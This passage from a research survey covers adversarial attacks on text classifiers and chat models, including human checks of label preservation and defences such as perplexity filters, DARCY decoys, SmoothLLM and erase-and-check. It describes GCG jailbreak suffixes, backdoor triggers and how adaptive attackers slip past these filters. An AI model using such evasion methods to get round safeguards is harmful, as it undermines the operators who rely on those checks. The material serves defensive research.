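The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. Under the old rules, TextFooler changed a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to one "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT labelled the result negative, as many readers would. One successful attack under the new rules changed only "film" to "films".

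A strict threshold also blocks harmless swaps between words whose vectors lie further apart, so the fall in success doesn't mean that nearly all of TextFooler's earlier successes were invalid. Many attackers only need an edit to preserve a review's correct label, and it can do that even if some of the review's meaning is lost.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked readers to label the sentiment of reviews. They ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed the altered reviews to 378 adults. Each participant first judged five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, none longer than 50 words. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected that a computer was involved in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals, close to the figures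 from the smaller study by Morris and colleagues.

The average hides large differences between attacks. The table shows six of the nine.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
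| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take replacement words from masked language models, which can propose "good" in place of "bad", a word that fits the sentence but reverses the review. Readers recovered the original labels of BAE and CLARE texts barely more often than they would have by guessing, yet they suspected these texts less than most others. For TextFooler, they recovered the label 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for original texts. TextFooler therefore passes this test of meaning, though it failed the one by Morris and colleagues.

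Readers also mislabel ordinary reviews, so the raw figures overstate how many labels changed. Let *v* be the share of altered reviews that kept their label, and suppose that the rest reversed completely. Readers would then give the reversed ones the original label only as often as they misjudge ordinary reviews, 11.2% of the time:

0.888*v* + 0.112(1 − *v*) = 0.719

This gives *v* = 0.78, so about 22% of the labels were reversed. The same calculation gives 43% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler. If the damaged reviews instead became ambiguous, with readers split evenly, 0.5 replaces 0.112 in the calculation and the damaged share over all nine attacks rises to 44%. The data don't show which case is closer to the truth.

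Changing more words made readers more suspicious but did not make them mislabel more reviews. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that readers found more grammar errors in texts they believed to be original. That finding may come from misreading the answers. Participants were asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means no errors, but the researchers seem to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. If "yes" is counted as no errors, readers suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found correct, as one would expect.

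### Edits and paraphrases before the same raters

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by applying the same procedure to word edits and generated sentences. (This Wang did not work on CAT-Gen.) They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models on five tasks. An automatic filter kept only texts that misled all three. It also dropped edits that changed more than 15% of the words and kept the generated sentences most similar to their originals by BERTScore. Five trained crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four chose the original label.

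The table compares success rates before and after all the filters. T3 shifts a latent vector computed for a whole sentence. SCPN is the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues.

| Attack | Kind | Film reviews | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 95.4% → 9.0% | 61.5% → 1.6% |
| BERT-Attack | Words from BERT | 39.8% → 4.0% | 65.0% → 2.6% |
| TextBugger | Misspellings | 88.1% → 8.9% | 69.4% → 8.9% |
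| T3 | Generated | 97.7% → 10.5% | 91.2% → 3.4% |
| SCPN | Generated | 65.4% → 6.9% | 87.7% → 6.8% |

Neither family is clearly better. T3 did best on film reviews, but its output can be close to an edit, and in one printed example it changed only "has" to "had". Misspellings did best on MultiNLI, and raters agreed more about the labels of misspelled texts than about those of any other attack in the table. People recognize "bybble" as a misspelling of "bubble", but a synonym that reads smoothly can leave them unsure what the sentence claims.

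According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its own breakdown attributes much less of this to the annotators' judgments. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts. Of the remainder, Wang and colleagues dropped 30% to 40% because annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. For example, if the filters remove 700 of 1,000 successful attacks, annotators see 300. They disagree about 105 of these, give 75 a new label and pass 120. The procedure discards 88% of the attacks, but the annotators rejected only 60% of those they saw, including the 25% to which they gave a clear new label.

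Some of that disagreement would occur without any attack. Individual annotators on SNLI matched the right label 89% of the time. If five annotators were each that accurate and erred independently, at least four would be right on only 90% of clean texts.

The raters also missed some changed labels. In one benchmark example, from a task about duplicate questions, the first question asked about learning mixed martial arts at 26 and the second about learning it at 24, so they were not duplicates. The first question was then paraphrased as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now ask about the same age, so the models that called them duplicates were right.

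### Whether a prefix changes the right answer

There is little comparable evidence from readers for universal triggers, so the claim that they preserve labels rests mostly on argument. The argument is strongest for a fixed suffix in AdvGLUE, "and true is true" repeated five times at the end of a hypothesis. The suffix is odd but always true, so it can't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues accepted such texts as valid without sending them to raters.

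"Nobody" is harder to judge because it produces strings such as "nobody a man is outside". One reader may ignore the extra word and keep the label "entailment". Another may repair the sentence to "nobody is outside", which contradicts a caption about a man in a park. A third may call the string meaningless and refuse to label it. It is unknown how many readers would respond in each of these ways to the pairs that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

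The models seem to have treated "nobody" as a sign of contradiction wherever it appeared. A model that understood the word as a negation should also change its answer on many contradiction pairs, because denying a false statement often makes it true. But "nobody" isn't among the five most effective words against contradiction pairs, and even the best of those left Decomposable Attention 64% accurate. On entailed pairs, contradiction is sometimes a defensible answer, though probably for reasons the models did not use. If half of the readers repaired the sentence, about 45 points of the fall in accuracy would still be errors.

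In their attack on the decision model Jev, Liu and colleagues rely on their ban on subject words to keep each document's correct label unchanged, and they report no check by human raters. The ban is convincing for long documents, since a suffix makes up about 0.5% of a full research paper and doesn't mention its subject. It is weaker for the shortest dataset, where Jev has to say whether "this question" asks about a person. Those questions average 15 tokens, and the suffix adds 12 more that resemble a question, so a reader might wonder which question is meant. Without that dataset, the share of documents flipped falls only from 43% to 41%. On film reviews, which are not part of that total, a suffix flipped 13 of 30.

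### How a changed label passes for transfer

Changed labels can inflate transfer even more than the success rate. Suppose an attack flips 80 of 100 correctly labelled reviews, and 30 of the 80 really have changed their sentiment. The reported success rate is 80%, the valid one 50%. Now send the 80 texts to a second model. It falls for 10 of the 50 valid ones, a true transfer rate of 20%. It also recognizes the new sentiment in 27 of the other 30, and the experiment counts those correct answers as errors. Apparent transfer is 37 of 80, or 46%. In general,

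apparent transfer = *vt* + (1 − *v*)*a*

where *v* is the share of texts that kept their label, *t* the true transfer rate and *a* the second model's accuracy on texts whose label changed. If many labels changed, a better second model can make the attack look more transferable. AdvGLUE's first filter has the same bias. It kept only texts that misled three models, and a text with a reversed label misleads every model that reads it correctly, so the raters probably saw more changed labels than the attacks produce on average.

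The formula can estimate how many of CAT-Gen's texts would need to have changed sentiment to explain its higher transfer rate. A retrained classifier mislabelled 50.7% of CAT-Gen's texts and 15.3% of TextFooler's. If both attacks truly transfer at 15.3%, and the classifier labels changed texts as accurately as ordinary reviews (91.9%), then 46% of CAT-Gen's successful texts would need to have changed sentiment to explain the whole gap. That seems a lot, so some of the advantage is probably real. But a similar share of BAE's texts changed sentiment when it replaced single words, and CAT-Gen rewrites much more of the text.

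Wang and colleagues, the CAT-Gen team, did not report any check by human readers. Apart from the "problem" added to the phone-case review, their printed examples mostly seem to keep their sentiment. "Good fluffy, southern mystery" became "good fabric, no thin", which still sounds like approval. But changing the product category can change the sentiment even when the rewriting is perfect, because the same words can praise one product and criticize another. For example, the mystery's reviewer called it "not as predictable as some", which is praise for a plot but would be a complaint about a coat's sizing.

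### What an attack costs per input

Suppose that a universal search takes *S* calls to the target model and a separate search for each input takes *q*. For *n* inputs, the universal search takes *S* calls in total and the separate searches take *nq*, not counting the attacked inputs themselves. If both methods succeed equally often, the universal trigger needs fewer calls once *n* exceeds *S*/*q*. If the trigger flips a share *u* of inputs and the separate searches flip a share *p*, the calls per flipped input are *S*/(*nu*) for the trigger and *q*/*p* for the separate searches, so the trigger needs fewer once *n* exceeds (*S*/*q*) × (*p*/*u*).

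The *FlipJev* tests of Liu and colleagues allow a comparison of universal and single-document searches on one target. The universal search tries up to 5,000 candidates and scores each on ten training documents, with one call per document, so its limit is 50,000 calls. The search for a single document can make up to 2,000 calls. At these limits, the two approaches use the same number of calls for 25 documents.

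In practice both kinds of search often stopped early. The universal searches used about 3,700 candidates on average, or 37,000 calls. Successful single-document searches typically needed about 1,400 calls, which puts the average including failures near 1,800. A universal search therefore uses fewer calls than separate searches when there are more than about 20 documents. The universal suffixes flipped 43% of new documents, while separate searches flipped 58 of 180 (32%). If the attacker cares only about how many documents flip, not which ones, the universal suffix needs fewer calls per flip after about 15 documents.

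Surprisingly, the universal suffix beat suffixes tailored to individual documents. A single-document search could in principle find the same suffix, so the likely reason is that the universal search was more thorough. It tried more candidates, and averaging over ten documents smoothed out the slight randomness in Jev's answers. The separate searches were still finding new flips when their budget ran out. The universal suffix won on encyclopedia entries by 63% to 5% but lost on news by 10% to 30%.

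The two kinds of search also overlap, because a suffix found on one input can work on others. Liu and colleagues took six suffixes, each found on a single email, and tried them unchanged on 49 other emails. The suffixes flipped between 12 and 21 of them. Finding each suffix had taken between 193 and 1,665 calls, far fewer than a universal search, although earlier searches had supplied the starting phrases. An attacker could therefore search on one input, reuse the result on others, and almost immediately save as many calls as the search took.

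Ordinary word edits take fewer queries per input, but the advantage shrinks when the edits have to preserve meaning. When Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler's search on short film reviews, it used 77 queries per review under the old rules and succeeded 91% of the time, or about 85 queries per success. Under the strict rules it stopped after an average of 27 queries but succeeded only 10.6% of the time, or about 256 queries per success. The genetic search raised the strict success rate to 12.0%, but it took about 37,000 queries per success, as many as an entire universal search against Jev.

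For a trained generator, the resources used in training take the place of *S*, so Ren and colleagues' review generator needed about 100,000 texts to overtake TextBugger.

### The three families side by side

AdvGLUE comes closest to testing all three families on the same models. All six of its standard pretrained models were less accurate on texts with distracting additions than on texts with edited words or restructured sentences. RoBERTa, for example, scored 42% on the additions, 50% on restructured sentences and 50% to 60% on word edits, depending on the type. But the additions include random web addresses as well as fixed phrases, so they are not all universal triggers. Raters also removed many of the edits and paraphrases but did not check the additions, so the scores can't be used to rank the families.

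The table therefore combines separate studies, and "no direct comparison" marks the cells whose figures come from a test without the other families.

| | Edited text | Universal prefix or suffix | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | After filters and raters, TextFooler's success on film reviews was 9.0% (Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE) | No direct comparison; a ban on subject words replaces raters (Liu and colleagues) | After the same procedure, the paraphrase network's success was 6.9% (Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE) |
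| Fluency | TextFooler had the lowest perplexity under one of three language models (Wang and colleagues, CAT-Gen) | No direct comparison; raters found half of the texts with fluent triggers unnatural (Song and colleagues) | CAT-Gen had the lowest perplexity under the other two (Wang and colleagues, CAT-Gen) |
| Cost per input | TextBugger took 0.05 seconds per text (Ren and colleagues) | No direct comparison; about 37,000 calls once, then no further search (Liu and colleagues) | The review generator took 0.014 seconds per text, after one to three hours of training (Ren and colleagues) |
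| Transfer | A retrained classifier mislabelled 15% of TextFooler's texts (Wang and colleagues, CAT-Gen) | No direct comparison; one word cut a held-out SNLI model to under 1% on entailed pairs (Wallace and colleagues) | The same classifier mislabelled 51% of CAT-Gen's texts, with labels unchecked (Wang and colleagues, CAT-Gen) |

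## Detecting attacks and training against them (2020 to 2026)

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" misleads a classifier, but its words look out of place, so a defender can search for such words before passing the text to the classifier. Other defences rely on triggers being found by gradient search, or on small changes often breaking them. Each defence works only against attacks with the property it relies on, and an attacker who knows the defence will try to design an attack without that property.

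### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter that deletes suspicious words. It computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text under GPT-2, then leaves out each word in turn and computes the perplexity *pᵢ* of the rest. The word's suspicion score is

*fᵢ* = *p*₀ − *pᵢ*

If a sentence has a perplexity of 400 with a word and 150 without it, the word scores 250. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without harming accuracy on ordinary texts.

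Qi and colleagues tested the ONION filter on backdoors, training-time attacks that teach the model to give a chosen label whenever a certain word or sentence appears. Across three datasets, the filter lowered attack success by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary texts by about one point. Because ONION uses only the text, it should also find a nonsense trigger from a gradient search, but these tests don't measure that.

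The filter cut the attack's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 100% to 38% when the trigger was one rare word. It missed the word in 222 of 912 reviews, and all of those attacks succeeded. Of the reviews where it deleted the word, 18% still got the attacker's label, though some of these were probably ordinary classifier errors. The filter also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review. Qi and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, to 89.95%, but their breakdown by number of deleted words gives an overall accuracy of 87.8%, a loss of 3.1 points.

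A complete sentence is harder to remove this way because leaving out one word can make the rest less fluent, so no single word looks suspicious. When the trigger was a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie", attack success on the same classifier fell by only 24 points. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a later test on AG's News in which two kinds of backdoor kept success rates of 98% to 100% after filtering, while the rate for a third fell to between 26% and 50%.

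### Rejecting unlikely prompts

A filter can also reject a whole prompt if its perplexity is too high. The average hides a short trigger in a long text, however. Suppose that 100 ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 each, which gives a perplexity of e³, or about 20. An attacker puts five tokens with a loss of 10 each in front. Ignoring any effect on the later tokens, the average loss becomes

(5 × 10 + 100 × 3) / 105 = 3.33

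and the perplexity rises only to 28. A filter that examines five tokens at a time finds a window with an average loss of 10 and a perplexity of about 22,000.

Whole-text perplexity also did not reliably detect an attack on document search. *Someone Hid It* (2026) reports that its altered documents had higher perplexity than the originals, but most were not among the 100 documents with the highest perplexity in collections of about 50,000.

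Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes, using ten-token windows for the windowed filter. They set each threshold at the highest value among AdvBench's harmful requests without suffixes. Across five open chat models, at most 1% of the attacked requests passed either filter. But the whole-text filter also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. On Guanaco, the windowed filter rejected 16%. Jain and colleagues consider such rejection rates untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of refusing them.

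Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked at which ordinary prompts cause false alarms. Short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English can have high perplexity under GPT-2. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

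The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Its F2 score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. All the GCG attacks used the program's default settings, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle suffixes of other lengths.

Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter. They added a perplexity term with a weight of 0.1 to GCG's loss and tried three suffix lengths.

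| Suffix length | Attack success without the filter | Suffixes that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

Putting more weight on low perplexity in GCG's loss made the attack ineffective, and Jain and colleagues conclude that GCG has trouble jailbreaking a model while keeping perplexity low. This is partly a weakness of GCG itself, since a generator such as AdvPrompter starts from readable text and doesn't have to remove gibberish afterwards.

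### Why fluent attacks pass

A perplexity filter ignores meaning, as *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates with three short sentences scored by GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A threshold of 1,000 would reject the harmless typo and accept the reversed opinion. It would also accept the eight-word NUTS triggers, whose perplexities were about 770 and 940 even without a review after them. A lower threshold would catch these triggers but reject more ordinary text. A suitable threshold also depends on the language model that computes the perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives this as one reason for computing perplexity from short word sequences instead.

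Generated attacks may contain no inserted fragment. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable instructions hidden in emails but poorly on readable ones.

People have similar trouble with generated text. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew the possible attacks looked for signs of tampering in chatbot responses. They flagged 97% of the responses that contained a fixed universal phrase. When an attack instead used a generated preamble to steer how the chatbot wrote, they flagged only 14% of the responses, about the same as the 12% they flagged among untouched ones.

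### Decoy triggers

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, used the trigger search itself to catch attackers. Their method, DARCY, plants weaknesses that a gradient search should find before any others:

1. For each label, choose one or more decoy words, such as "queen gambit" for positive reviews. The program looks for words that move a text far from the other labels in the classifier's last layer.
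2. Put the decoys in front of some negative training reviews, label these reviews positive, and train the classifier on them together with the ordinary data.
3. Train a detector to recognize texts with decoys from the output of the classifier's last layer.

An attacker who searches for a prefix that makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive will probably find a decoy or a similar word. The detector uses the classifier's internal output because searching the text for "queen gambit" would miss the similar words.

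Le and colleagues tested DARCY with recurrent, convolutional and BERT classifiers on four datasets. With five decoys per label, it caught 95% to 100% of ordinary trigger attacks, and the classifiers' F1 scores on clean texts fell by less than two points. The false alarm rates in their table range from 0.1% to 11% and average 3.1%, although Le and colleagues say the average is less than 1%. If one text in 1,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 3.1% would produce about 31 false alarms for each real attack.

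The results depend on what the attacker knows.

| Attacker | Detection with one decoy per label | Detection with more decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the ordinary search | 79–100% | 95–100% with five |
| Skips the 20 best candidates at each step | 2–88% | 72–100% with five |
| Knows about the decoys and trains a copy of the detector | near 0% | about 90% with more than five, above 98% with ten or more |

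Adding decoys helps because the attacker has to avoid all of them. But when the attacker could use the real detector in the search, extra decoys helped much less, and detection fell sharply regardless of how many there were. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes triggers that DARCY misses because they make the internal features of attacked texts similar to those of ordinary texts.

DARCY also does little against an attacker who doesn't run this search on the defended model or a copy of it. Such an attacker could find "nobody" by counting words in the training data, or have a language model write a misleading review. The decoys also add a weakness, because the classifier has learned to label a negative review positive when it contains one, so an attacker can use a decoy as a trigger if the detector fails.

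### Breaking the trigger with random changes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes are fragile. Some random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters lowered attack success on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. A defender doesn't know which part of a prompt is the suffix, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes characters throughout each one. The chat model answers every copy, a separate test classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

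Robey and colleagues calculate how often this works under one assumption: the attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed. Let α be the probability that a random copy meets this condition. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*

where the sum runs over all *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*.

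In a toy prompt of ten characters, five of them in the suffix, there are 45 ways to choose two characters to change in each copy. Of these, 35 include at least one suffix character and 10 include two. So α is 35/45, or 0.78, if changing one suffix character breaks the attack, and 10/45, or 0.22, if it takes two.

| Copies | Defence succeeds if one change is enough | Defence succeeds if two are necessary |
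|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |
| 11 | 98% | 2% |

More copies help only if most of them break the attack. Otherwise, adding copies to the vote makes the defence worse. The guarantee depends on how fragile the suffix is, which the defender must estimate from known attacks. A readable request that still works after a few typos doesn't meet the guarantee's assumption for small *k*.

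Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also reduced the success of AmpleGCG's suffixes to nearly zero and resisted a version of GCG adapted to it. The defense requires one model response per copy and slightly reduces quality on ordinary tasks. The attention-based mitigation of Ben-Tov and colleagues avoids the extra responses.

Jain and colleagues disrupted adversarial suffixes by having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt. Attack success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix, but the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by 10% to 15%. Paraphrasing can't protect a model that complies with harmful requests even without a suffix. Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests without a suffix and 88% of the paraphrased attacks. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can also attack the paraphraser itself. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and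 colleagues found an input that made it return all ten tokens of an adversarial string.

Splitting words into unusual tokens, a milder change, lowered attack success on Vicuna only to 52%. It also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%.

Later methods are designed to do less damage to ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses changes that keep a prompt's meaning instead of random character changes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most such defences need a second language model, which adds computation and may itself need protection. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically and reports that its own method works against adaptive attacks.

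### Deleting tokens until the original request returns

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a method with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile a suffix is. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit *d*, and after each deletion runs a safety filter that labels the result harmful or safe. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

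The proof starts with a harmful request that the filter flags. If an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end, deleting the last 12 tokens restores the original request, so the filter flags it. This holds for any added tokens, as long as there are no more than *d* of them.

The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no adversarial text added. On AdvBench, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The DistilBERT figure probably overstates performance on new requests, because the model's training examples also came from AdvBench, which is repetitive. With *d* = 20, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

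The number of checks grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere. The table uses a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 2,000 |
| At separate positions throughout | more than 10²⁰ |

Each extra shortened version also gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts as well. They also tried faster methods without a guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of GCG attacks.

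The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, deleting tokens won't recover the original, so the filter has to recognize the new wording. The method also doesn't carry over directly to sentiment classification. A safety filter can reject a prompt because one shortened version is harmful, but a positive review is still positive even if one of its fragments sounds negative.

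### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. In its full form, the program generates new attacks on the current model at every step, because a model trained to resist one trigger may still be vulnerable to another.

In principle, resistance to some attacks implies resistance to others. Using the notation of the 2019 search, with *y* for the correct label, the best universal prefix gives an average loss of

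max*ₜ* E[*L*(*y*, *f*(*t*; *x*))]

while choosing the best prefix for each text separately gives

E[max*ₜ* *L*(*y*, *f*(*t*; *x*))]

The second value is at least as large as the first. Suppose that prefix A gives losses of 2.0 and 0.1 on two reviews, and prefix B gives 0.1 and 2.0. Each prefix gives an average loss of 1.05, but an attacker who can choose a different prefix for each review gets an average of 2.0. A classifier with a low average loss even when the worst prefix is chosen for each review would therefore resist every universal prefix of the same length. The reverse doesn't hold, and neither result covers word edits or generated text.

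The experiments suggest that training has to include each family of attacks. In the CAT-Gen study, training on word replacements barely helped against generated reviews, and vice versa. Covering even one family thoroughly is hard. Le and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to DARCY. The defender runs the trigger search several times and trains a detector on the results. This detector caught 88% to nearly 100% of attacks on three datasets but only 37% to 68% on SST. They attribute the lower rates to SST's many artifacts, which the defender's searches did not fully cover.

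The added texts also need correct labels. About 43% of BAE's successful edits reversed a review's sentiment, according to the estimate from human readers cited earlier. Training on those reviews with their original labels would teach the classifier to make mistakes. A model that learns to ignore "nobody" everywhere will also make errors on sentences in which the word matters.

In 2023, the main obstacle to adversarial training for chat models was computation. Adversarial training on images needs fewer than ten gradient steps per attack, but a GCG suffix takes thousands of model evaluations. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. Further training of this kind reduced Alpaca's compliance with harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but compliance was still 95% when a GCG suffix was added. The starting model rarely refused anything, so the experiment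 is weak evidence about training a model that already refuses reliably. When they also trained the model to lower the probability of harmful replies, it ended up repeating the same token. Generators such as AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter have since greatly reduced the computation needed to produce new suffixes, though these may not represent the suffixes a fresh search would find.

### Reading a reported detection rate

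Researchers reported in 2025 that many published defences fail once the attacker adapts to them. A detection rate measured against attackers who don't know the defence is therefore best read as an upper limit.

A filter's protection also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Jain and colleagues' ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If success and passing the filter were independent, an attempt would do both with a probability of about 17%, and at least one of ten independent attempts would do both with a probability of 84%. If the operator closed an account after the first flagged prompt, the attacker's chance would fall to about 20%. But the same filter flags 8.9% of ordinary instructions, so an ordinary user would lose the account after about 11 prompts on average.
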